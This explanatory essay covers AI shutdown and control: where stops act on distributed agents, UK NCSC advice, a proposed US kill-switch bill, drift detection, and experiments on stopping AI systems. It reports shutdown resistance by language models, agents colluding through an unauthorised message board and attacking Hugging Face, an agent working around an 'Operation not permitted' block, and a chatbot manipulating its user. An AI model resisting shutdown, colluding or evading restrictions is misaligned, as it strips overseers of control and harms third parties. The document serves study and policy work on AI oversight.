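The conditions also require constant supervision, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt therefore describe a second route, shutdown alignment, in which the agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone has asked. This is close to what Russell's robot would do if it understood people well enough, but it doesn't guarantee that people are in control. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. It shuts down whenever the user would really want it to, so it counts as aligned. But if the next user sees through the manipulation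 and honestly tells it to stop, a chatbot that still does the opposite will keep running.

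## Placing the stop on AI agents that run across many computers

Cutting a drone's power stops its software, radio and motors together because all three are in one machine. An AI software agent often has parts running on computers that belong to different companies, so switching off one part can leave the others working. Even if the agent always obeys an order to stop, someone still has to decide where the stop should act.

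### How a software agent acts

Suppose the delivery company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent consists of an AI model and a program around it, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls a harness. The harness connects the model to files, accounts and other software, and it determines what the agent can actually do. Paying an invoice takes five steps:

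1. The harness sends the model the task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with text that proposes an action, such as paying £4,000 to a battery supplier.
3. The harness checks that its rules allow the action. It then sends an instruction to the bank with a credential, a digital key which shows that the instruction comes from the company.
4. The bank checks the credential and makes the payment.
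5. The harness adds the bank's reply to the record and goes back to the first step.

The model only produces text, and only when the harness requests it. It may run on the AI company's computers, while the harness runs on rented machines in a data centre and the payment system runs at the bank. Homeland Security News Wire points out that telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use its tools. The model might output "I have stopped" while a script the agent started an hour earlier keeps sending payments.

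### What each stop leaves running

| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Model: the AI company stops answering requests | New decisions by that model | Scripts and scheduled jobs that need no new decisions, or a harness that switches to another model |
| Harness: the operator ends the program | New actions by that copy | Other copies, and separate programs that it started |
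| Credentials: the operator cancels a key | New instructions that need the key | Payments the bank has already accepted, and anything the agent can do with other keys |
| Network: the operator blocks connections | Traffic across the blocked boundary | Work on either side of the boundary |
| Computing power: the operator switches off the machines | Everything on those machines | Everything on other machines |
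| Outside service: the bank refuses the agent's instructions | New effects at that bank | The agent itself, which can try elsewhere |

Switching off the machines is most like cutting a drone's motors. It works whatever the software is doing, but it can also erase the only list of payments in progress. Blocking the network stops the agent from reaching the bank, but it also stops the operator from using that connection to cancel payments. As in shutting down a chemical plant, the order of the steps matters. If there is time, the operator should prevent new payments, cancel the pending ones, withdraw the credentials and only then switch off the machines. If the agent is emptying the account, the operator may have to cut everything first and sort out the pending payments later.

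Cancelling a credential may also take time to work. Some services check every request against a current list of valid keys, but others issue a temporary pass and accept it until it expires. If the agent can make r payments a minute and its pass has T minutes left, the number it can still make is at most

N = r × T

At two payments a minute, an agent with 50 minutes left on its pass could make another 100 payments after the operator cancels the key. A five-minute pass would limit it to 10.

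### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026. Its recommendations include short-lived credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice followed several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had sanctioned, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. The NCSC tells organisations to run every agent in a sandbox that controls what it can reach. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should also always be able to "pull the plug" and halt the agent immediately.

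Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, a consultant's summary of the advice, lists four levels of network access:

1. The agent can use the whole internet.
2. It can reach only destinations on an approved list.
3. It can reach only the service that runs its model.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

The NCSC recommends blocking everything by default and allowing only what the task requires. The payment agent has to reach the bank, so it needs level 2. The level also affects who can stop the agent. At level 3, the AI company can halt new decisions by refusing requests. At level 4, the model no longer depends on the company's computers, so the company can't do this and the operator needs a working stop of its own.

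The NCSC also wants each agent to have its own account, with permissions limited to the task. Heaton explains that if something odd happens, staff can then tell which agent did it and switch off only that one. They should count every key and login the agent holds as part of its "blast radius", meaning everything it could damage. Even without permission to change files, an agent that can read private data and connect to the outside world can leak the data, and stopping it afterwards will not make the data private again.

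The NCSC warns against relying only on the safeguards inside a model, because people can bypass them. Agents can also find weaknesses in the controls around them, so the NCSC considers a single layer of sandboxing insufficient for high-stakes work.

### A payment that has already gone

Suppose a fraudster sends the delivery company an invoice that looks like the battery supplier's but has different bank details. The agent instructs the bank to pay £40,000. Three seconds later, an employee spots the mistake and stops the harness. The off-switch prevents any further instructions, but the bank already has this one and will still carry it out.

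Whether the employee can still cancel the payment depends on the bank's schedule, which the delivery company doesn't control. If the bank collects payments during the day and sends them together at 5 p.m., the employee can cancel this one before then. If the bank sends payments instantly, the fraudster may already have the money, and getting it back will require help from the bank that received it.

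If the agent makes 10 payments an hour from 9 a.m. and someone stops it at 3 p.m., it will have sent 60 instructions. Staff can still cancel all 60 under the daily batch, but they may be unable to cancel any if the bank has since switched to instant payments. The agent and its off-switch would work as before, so a test that checked only whether the harness ended would give the same result under both systems.

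The stop can also leave the company unsure whether a payment went through, if the harness ends after sending the instruction but before receiving the bank's reply. Sending the instruction again could pay the supplier twice, while assuming it succeeded could leave the supplier unpaid. Engineers usually deal with this by giving each instruction a unique reference, so that the bank can ignore repeats. But if the bank stores references for only 24 hours and the company keeps the agent off for three days while it investigates, the bank would treat a repeat as a new payment. Staff therefore need to check the account before they restart the agent.

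Other effects besides payments can outlast a stop. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, commented on a news report about a person who used an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant got around the limit on how far ahead customers could book. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Switching the assistant off would not have restored that customer's place.

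In a cyber test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent left material on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. AISI could end the test, but the material was on GitHub's computers, so AISI worked with GitHub to remove it.

### Copies, queues and other agents

A company may run many copies of the same agent. Data centres often use a supervisor program that restarts anything that stops unexpectedly, because most unexpected stops are crashes. Unless someone tells the supervisor that a stop is deliberate, it may replace a stopped copy with a new one.

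Suppose 200 copies are running and an order to stop has an independent 99 per cent chance of working on each. The chance that all of them stop is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a stop order works on 99 per cent of 200 running copies of an agent, two survive on average. If each surviving copy can start one new copy a minute, their number doubles every minute and reaches 256 after seven minutes. A 99 per cent success rate may be good enough when copies can't multiply, because the operator can repeat the order. When they can, the operator has to repeat it faster than they spread.

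It is usually quicker to cut off something that all the copies need, such as the model or the connection to the bank, but this also stops copies that are doing useful work. Separate accounts let a company stop copies more precisely, but stopping all of them then takes 200 cancellations instead of one. A company can have both options if it places the separate accounts under a group account that it can cancel as a whole.

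Stopping every copy of an agent does not stop the work those copies have already queued. If the agents have added 3,000 payments to a list for another program to send overnight, that program will send them unless someone clears or freezes the list. An agent may also have passed a task to another company's agent, which the first company cannot switch off. Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience covers part of this problem, because it does not count an agent as fully shut down if it leaves other agents running.

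### The intrusion at Hugging Face

During an internal test of cyber abilities in July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

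Hugging Face could therefore see the harm and protect its own systems, but it had no way to switch off computers at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible for the attack, although it could switch them off. A better off-switch on OpenAI's computers would not have solved this problem, because someone first had to connect the attack with the agents.

A stop at the target doesn't depend on the agent obeying or on anyone finding its owner. But it protects only that target, so every other organisation has to detect the agents itself. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

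The NCSC advises organisations to make their agents' activity easy for others to recognise. A target that sees something suspicious could then contact the owner within minutes. This should help with ordinary mistakes, but an agent that has escaped its controls may use a route that doesn't identify its owner. After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that detecting incidents after they happen would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

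### Two models withdrawn from everyone

A month before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic could shut off its models for everyone, but not just for the people the government wanted to exclude. It had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Perez reports that the company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

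The withdrawal met the order's requirements but also cut off people the order did not cover. If, hypothetically, one user in five was a foreign national, four permitted users lost access for every one the government wanted to exclude. A control that can suspend one account or all accounts cannot exclude only foreign nationals unless the company knows which accounts are theirs, and Anthropic's systems could not apply this new distinction.

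A withdrawal like this stops the model but leaves the customers' harnesses running. If an agent was halfway through a task, its harness would have received error messages instead of the model's decisions. Depending on how its developers had written it, the harness might have waited, switched to another model or left the task unfinished.

The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It restored access in stages, after training a filter that blocked the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover how to restore access. Someone has to decide what evidence is enough for a restart, or a precautionary stop could last indefinitely.

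### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Someone intervened in both of these cases, but Perez found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of his 1,213 incidents of AI harm. He started with about 1,400 incidents and had two language models from different laboratories classify them independently, using rules he had fixed in advance.

Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the study found that the gap was mostly in legal authority or institutions for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly in technical capacity for physical harms and AI agents. A law that let a regulator order a stop might therefore help with a harmful recommendation system, but for many agents someone would first have to build a working stop.

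The 80 per cent figure covers only incidents that caused harm, so it does not measure how often people fail to stop dangerous systems. Suppose that 1,000 systems start to misbehave. People stop 700 before they do any harm and 60 after harm has begun, and they never stop the other 240, which also do harm. A collection of harmful incidents would contain only 300 of these cases, and people would have failed to stop 240 of them, or 80 per cent, even though they stopped 76 per cent of all 1,000 systems.

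The classifications could also be wrong. Using two models from different laboratories guards against the quirks of one model, but both could misread a vague report in the same way. If a report doesn't mention that someone switched the system off, the case may look like one with no stop. Deciding what was missing is harder still, because it means judging something that didn't happen. The division between legal and technical gaps helps show where to look for solutions, but it is weaker evidence of the exact size of each gap.

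### Who may order a stop

Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve and when the system may restart.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, these systems must be designed so that the people an organisation assigns to oversee them can interrupt them. The article does not itself give a regulator the power to order a stop. It also covers only the uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably don't include paying a company's invoices.

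No US federal law specifies who may halt a running AI system. The order to Anthropic was an export-control measure, and the government did not publish it or state its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier recognised the risks of advanced AI and of agents but did not specify who could order a company to stop one.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US bill, would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. PolicyRisk's tracking page listed the bill as in committee in late August.

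The bill covers AI systems that used computing power worth more than $100 million in their development. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to stop the model from answering, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as:

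- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

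The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could matter a great deal because the sponsors introduced the bill in response to the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out. The company could reply that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The revenue test is also unclear for new systems, since a literal reading might leave out a model released this year, which would have earned nothing last year. The Secretary could change the revenue test by regulation, although the first update might not come until 90 days after the bill became law. The bill gives the Secretary no such power over the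 definition of a covered incident.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expects the Cyber Security and Resilience bill to include protections on AI, with a particular focus on reporting and disclosing incidents, according to TechRadar. An executive at the security company Okta told TechRadar he hoped the bill would also consider kill switches.

### The case for and against a mandated switch

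Ted Lieu argues that AI systems need a kill switch and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to use it (Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The order to Anthropic supports his second point. The government acted without a law establishing that authority and process, so the company had no dedicated way to contest the decision. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe systems, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

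A company may also hesitate to stop a profitable system, since it loses the revenue while other people may suffer most of the harm. The bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company that earned $500 million a year from the system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be a strong deterrent. If it earned $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day, the maximum fine would be less than a fifth of its daily revenue from the system. For the largest companies, the threat of a court order might matter more.

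The main argument against a mandated switch is that many other organisations depend on these systems. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises concerns about business continuity. If a hospital and a payments company use the same model, stopping it to protect the public from one of its uses may cut off both. An attacker who gained control of the switch could cause the same disruption. TechRadar describes the Trump administration's more general objection, that slowing AI development would let China take the lead.

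The bill addresses some of the disruption. It would require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider slower or partial measures, such as limiting how fast a model runs or disabling one of its abilities. The Secretary would also have to consider moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. These options make a mandated switch easier to defend than one that only allows an immediate, full shutdown, provided that companies prepare them in advance.

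A government order would also be slow compared with an agent. The Secretary would have to consult two other officials, while the payment agent needs only seconds to send an instruction. An order is therefore better suited to keeping a dangerous system off than to preventing its first harmful action, which requires an automatic stop or someone already watching. The order may also fail to reach every copy. If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, the developer can stop its own service but not the copies on other people's computers.

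Perez would require companies to maintain a working stop at each place where an agent can be halted, and would give authorities emergency power over the infrastructure that agents run on. He also wants evaluators and regulators to have the evidence they need to decide whether to stop an agent. Because he expects some stops to fail anyway, he would add fallbacks that do not depend on AI. For example, the delivery company could keep a list of approved suppliers and have an employee who knows how to pay them by hand.

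## Noticing that conditions have changed while there is still time

The delivery company's payment agent would stop just as promptly after its bank switched to instant payments, but stopping would no longer save the money. Staff would learn this in time only if they were tracking how quickly the bank sent payments. Likewise, a written record of when a stop is safe helps during operation only if someone measures the conditions it lists.

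### From assumptions to measurements

To monitor an assumption, a designer needs a sensor, a limit, and actions to take when a reading passes the limit or is missing. The table lists these for the drone's flight home, with invented limits.

| The return relies on | Sensor | Limit | Action past the limit | Action if the reading is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working radio link | Time since the last heartbeat signal | 3 seconds | Fly home | The same, since silence is the reading |
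| Enough battery | Flight time left over after the return, at the measured wind | 60 seconds | Turn back | Assume a headwind of 10 m/s |
| An open air corridor | The city's airspace notices | Any closure | Take the second route | Treat the corridor as closed after 5 minutes |
| An empty landing field | A camera at the field | Anyone on the field | Use the second field | Use the second field |
| Software that can't change its radio settings | A comparison of its permissions with the approved list | Any difference | Stay on the ground | Stay on the ground |

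Missing readings are easy to overlook. A program that fills gaps with zeros will report calm air when the wind sensor fails, and a frozen sensor may keep sending its last value. Each reading needs a time stamp so that the software can reject old ones.

The limit also has to leave enough time to respond:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act ≤ time left before the point of no return

Every monitor also adds false alarms, so five monitors with low false-alarm rates can together needlessly turn back far more flights than any one of them would.

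### A detector for small, lasting changes

A single wind reading is a poor guide because gusts come and go. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page described a detector, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, that adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. Let x_t be how far reading t lies above its normal average, in standard deviations (the usual size of the scatter). The detector keeps a running total

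S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t is above a threshold h.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of lecture slides, explains why the formula subtracts k and resets to zero. A plain total would wander further from zero over time even if nothing had changed. Subtracting k pulls it down in normal conditions, so only a lasting rise of more than k can keep pushing it up. The reset discards old evidence of normal conditions, which would otherwise delay the alarm. The best k is half the shift the designer wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A two-sided detector has a second total that tracks falls in the same way.

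*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, applies the method to 15 simulated readings whose average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upward total is 0.14 before the rise and grows after it.

| Reading | x_t | S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
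| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

All 15 readings are less than three standard deviations from the old average, so a simple alarm set at that limit would not have gone off.

For a two-sided detector with these settings, the textbook gives an average of 10.38 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 465.44 readings between false alarms. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, which Bourazas includes, lets us check both numbers by hand. For one total, the average number of readings before an alarm is about

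(e^(2mb) − 2mb − 1) / (2m²)

where b = h + 1.166 and m is k minus the size of the shift. Here b = 6.166. With no shift, m = 0.5 and the result is (476.3 − 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or about 938. Two totals raise false alarms twice as often, which gives 469. With a shift of 1, m = −0.5 and the result is (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or 10.3. Both are within 1 per cent of the textbook's values.

*A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) found no convincing reason to prefer the more elaborate versions it tested over the plain detector with k = 0.5. Engineers can also use the detector on software. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) proposes it for noticing when the data reaching a machine-learning system have drifted.

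### The drone in a new wind

Suppose the drone has flown for 400 seconds in still air. It is 6,000 metres out with 800 seconds of battery left when a wind of 5 metres per second sets in behind it. It now flies away from base at 20 metres per second but will come back at only 10. If it carries on for t seconds before turning, it gets home only if

(6,000 + 20t) / 10 ≤ 800 − t

This gives t ≤ 66.7, so it must turn within 67 seconds. On its still-air plan, it would carry on for 200.

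Suppose also that the drone's wind readings normally have a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, so the new wind is a shift of one standard deviation. With a reading every 10 seconds, the detector takes 104 seconds on average to raise the alarm. By then the drone is 8,080 metres out and needs 808 seconds to get home, but has only 696 seconds of battery left. With a reading every 5 seconds, the alarm comes after 52 seconds on average, and the drone gets home with 44 seconds of battery to spare.

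Faster readings also make false alarms more frequent. The 465 readings between false alarms now take 39 minutes instead of 78, so one occurs about once in every two 20-minute flights. A false alarm does no harm once the drone is already on its way home, but about 23 per cent of flights would have one during the 600-second outward leg. The operator could roughly halve that figure by dropping the downward total, since a wind that helps the drone home needs no alarm.

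Detection time also varies widely around the 52-second average. If we treat the total as a random walk with a steady upward drift, the alarm comes after the 67-second deadline about one time in five. A more precise sensor would help more than faster readings. If the scatter were only 2.5 metres per second, the same wind would be a shift of two standard deviations, which takes 4 readings to detect. Even at one reading every 10 seconds, detection would take 40 seconds, and false alarms would still be 78 minutes apart.

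These calculations treat the detector's readings as independent, but when readings come every 5 seconds, a ten-second gust affects two or three in a row. In an example from Bourazas, a moderate correlation between neighbouring readings cuts the average interval between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The interval can also be far from its calculated value when the readings don't follow a bell curve, according to *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009). An operator should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on recordings of ordinary flights before relying on the calculated one.

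Other wind speeds change both the deadline and the detection time. The table uses the original sensor with a reading every 5 seconds.

| New wind | Time left to turn | Average time to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | 133 seconds | 190 seconds |
| 5 m/s | 67 seconds | 52 seconds |
| 10 m/s | None: the deadline was 67 seconds before the wind set in | 20 seconds |

On average, the detector saves the drone only in the middle wind. The weakest wind leaves more time to turn back, but it takes so long to distinguish from gusts that the alarm comes just before the planned turn. The strongest wind is easy to detect, but the drone can no longer get home against it from 6,000 metres out.

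### Four responses and what they cost

Wider margins don't require a detector, but they shorten the drone's range on every flight. Turning at 7,200 metres, to allow for a headwind of 5 metres per second, reduces it by a fifth. The operator can set this margin as a distance or a time, and the choice matters when the wind changes. In still air, "turn at 7,200 metres" and "turn at 480 seconds" are the same rule. With the new wind behind it, the drone reaches 7,200 metres after 460 seconds and has 740 seconds of battery left for a 720-second return. If it waits until 480 seconds, it is 7,600 metres out and needs 760 seconds to return, but has only 720 seconds of battery left.

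Recomputing the turn-back point keeps the full range on calm days, but the new point is only as good as the wind estimate. The textbook gives a formula for estimating the new average at the moment of the alarm:

old average + σ × (k + S/N)

Here σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of readings since the total was last zero. In its example, the estimated rise is 5.2, a fifth below the true rise of about 6.5. If the drone made the same error, it would estimate the wind at 4 metres per second and turn back after 93 seconds instead of 67, which would leave it 800 metres short of base. It should keep updating its estimate and turn back earlier to allow for error, although this reduces its range.

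Several backup behaviours can save a drone that detects the wind too late to return to base. One is to land at a closer pad. With readings every 10 seconds, the drone is 8,080 metres out when it detects the wind and can fly only 6,960 metres back. It can easily reach a pad 4,500 metres from base, which is 3,580 metres away. The company has to rent the pad, keep it clear, monitor its condition and send someone to collect the drone.

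The operator can also make an expiring permission depend on the weather. Suppose the drone may fly outward for 60 seconds at a time, and only after a weather station near the route has confirmed that the wind is within limits. If the wind exceeds those limits just after a confirmation, the drone still turns back within 60 seconds, as long as the station detects the change by its next check. A heartbeat signal would not provide this protection, because it shows only that the link works. However, the outward flight needs ten confirmations, and if each has a 1 in 100 chance of getting lost, about 10 per cent of flights turn back needlessly.

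For winds up to 5 metres per second, the distance rule is the most dependable choice, because it works without a wind reading. A company that needs to keep the range could combine a better sensor with a landing pad for when the alarm comes too late.

### AI agents in altered environments

An AI agent can in principle notice a changed environment by itself. How well it does so matters because, as Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point out, problems can persist unnoticed over many steps between human checks. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, a study from September 2026, tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They built pairs of tasks as follows:

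1. An AI model solves an ordinary task, and an analysis of its attempts lists what they took for granted, such as permission to write to a folder.
2. The software changes the environment so that one of these assumptions is false. The instructions and the test for success stay the same, and nothing in the instructions mentions the change.
3. It keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, a revised solution works and the model solves the task at least once.

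Each of seven models ran five times on each version of 345 tasks. The table gives the success rates for the largest set, which has 140 pairs.

| Model | Familiar environment | Altered environment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
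| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

The average fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent in the first set, from 63.6 to 37.6 per cent in the second and from 56.2 to 39.8 per cent in the third. A company that chose between GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi-2.6 based on their scores in the familiar environment would pick the one that copes worse with change.

When Singh and colleagues told the agents exactly what had changed, the agents recovered 72 per cent of the lost performance on average. Failing to notice the change was only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised that something was different in about 80 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 per cent of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. The weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

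*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that agents can fail to respond to what they find. The researchers left complete solutions where agents would find them. On one set of tasks, the agents came across the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. Some may have left it alone because using it looked like cheating, so this is weaker evidence of a failure to respond.

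*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could work out a hidden rule that changed without warning. The models could run as many trial cases as they liked. On a 0–100 scale for identifying what had changed, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64, GPT-6 Sol 48 and GPT-6 Luna 10. Checking more often was not enough, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran the most trials and scored 45.

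These experiments measure whether agents complete their tasks, not whether they stay safe. An agent that gives up when conditions change fails the test, even though an operator may want it to give up. More worryingly, an agent can pass by working around a block. In one of the altered tasks, the usual command for starting a server in the background returned the error "Operation not permitted", and the successful agent started the server another way. Singh and colleagues count this as good adaptation, and the block was only an artificial obstacle, but an operator's deliberate restriction could produce the same message. They acknowledge that an agent may complete a task by violating operational constraints.

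Training can make agents more adaptable. A small model trained on both altered and ordinary tasks solved 29.5 per cent of new altered tasks, compared with 11.1 per cent when trained only on ordinary tasks. Developers who train agents this way should also check whether the agents have become more likely to work around a stop.

Putting the monitor outside the agent is safer. The delivery company's payment system could read the status the bank returns for each payment. If the bank marks a payment as sent before 5 p.m., staff can no longer count on the daily batch to give them time to cancel. The system could then hold all further payments until an employee approves them, whether or not the agent has noticed the change.

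### Changes that monitoring misses

A monitor can't detect a change that affects nothing it measures. A drone that tracks only wind, battery charge and its radio link will return to its landing field as usual even if a fair has opened there. Engineers can catch some problems they didn't foresee by measuring effects. If the drone compares the battery charge it uses per kilometre with the amount expected, it can detect the extra use caused by a chipped rotor, ice or an overweight parcel without a sensor for any of them. But the fair doesn't affect battery use, so engineers still have to think of monitoring the field.

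A monitor can also depend on the false assumption it is supposed to check. Suppose the drone has no airspeed sensor, and its software uses a fixed airspeed of 15 metres per second. The software estimates the wind by subtracting this from the drone's speed over the ground. A damaged rotor then cuts the true airspeed to 12 in still air. The software measures a ground speed of 12 on the way out and calculates a headwind of 3 and a return speed of 18. The drone therefore flies out for 720 seconds and turns back at 8,640 metres. The return would take another 720 seconds, but the battery has only 480 left, so the drone comes down 2,880 metres short. A drone with no wind monitor that turned at half battery would have got home.

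Singh and colleagues report a similar mistake by a software agent. The task was to count error messages in log files, which the altered environment stored in a different text encoding. The agent's search tool looked for the words in the old encoding and found none. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search with the same tool, got zeros again and accepted them. In another run, GPT-5.4-mini examined the raw contents of the files instead, found the new encoding and counted correctly.

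The drone needs the same kind of independent check, such as a wind reading from a weather station. If the station reports calm air while the drone calculates a headwind, one of them is wrong, and the drone should use the more cautious figure to decide when to turn back. A ground station may miss wind higher up, though, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than disagreement.

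## Testing whether a system stops

Even if a monitor raises the alarm in time, the system still has to stop. Testers can check directly whether it does by ordering it to stop many times and counting the failures. The non-compliance rate is the share of these test runs in which the system does not stop. It depends on what the testers count as stopping, how they word the order and when they give it.

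### The gridworld test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* contains an early test of this kind. A learning agent moves around a warehouse drawn as a grid, earning 50 points for reaching a goal and losing 1 point for every step. It must cross a square where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the run ends at step 100. The agent can also take a detour over a button that disables the interruption.

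*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) have since given the same task to language models. According to the first paper, an uninterrupted agent scores 42 if it takes the direct route and 38 if it presses the button first. An interrupted agent never reaches the goal and scores −100. The direct route therefore averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, so an agent that maximises its score presses the button.

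The original researchers trained two learning algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its own current policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory had predicted. But Rainbow passed only after a small change to its code made it learn from the move that actually took place. Before the change, the program recorded the agent's chosen move even when the interruption had replaced it with a different one, an error that the proof about Q-learning could not have revealed.

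A2C tends to be unstable, so the published results leave out the worst quarter of the training runs to reduce variation. Someone approving a machine for use would most want to see those runs. The off-switch task kept the same layout after training. In a separate task, the researchers moved a bridge over a lake of lava by one square, and both algorithms failed, sometimes by heading straight into the lava. Rainbow's success with the off-switch was therefore shown only in the warehouse layout it trained on.

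### Language models with unfinished work

Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad describes, asked 13 leading language models to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

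In those runs, the models had no instruction to allow a shutdown. Adding one cut the resistance rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when the instruction explicitly covered unfinished tasks. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

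Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar experiment with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

| Version of the experiment | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if a shutdown message comes | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
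| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown message comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent is not directly comparable with Schlatter and colleagues' figures. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model looked around first and then complied. In some of the failures, the model did nothing because it took that to be the right way to accept the shutdown.

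Google DeepMind concludes that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. The model was told to finish the problems but also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them, and in its written reasoning it kept returning to the unfinished task. If the model had valued its own survival, it should have resisted more when it faced replacement, but it complied every time.

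A reader objected in the comments that this is exactly the behaviour to worry about, since the theory of why agents resist shutdown never assumed that they value survival for its own sake. A clear instruction can suppress the behaviour in one situation, but developers can't write one for every situation. Another commenter replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one assigned task is different from having learned to preserve oneself in general, and argued that these experiments are evidence only of the first.

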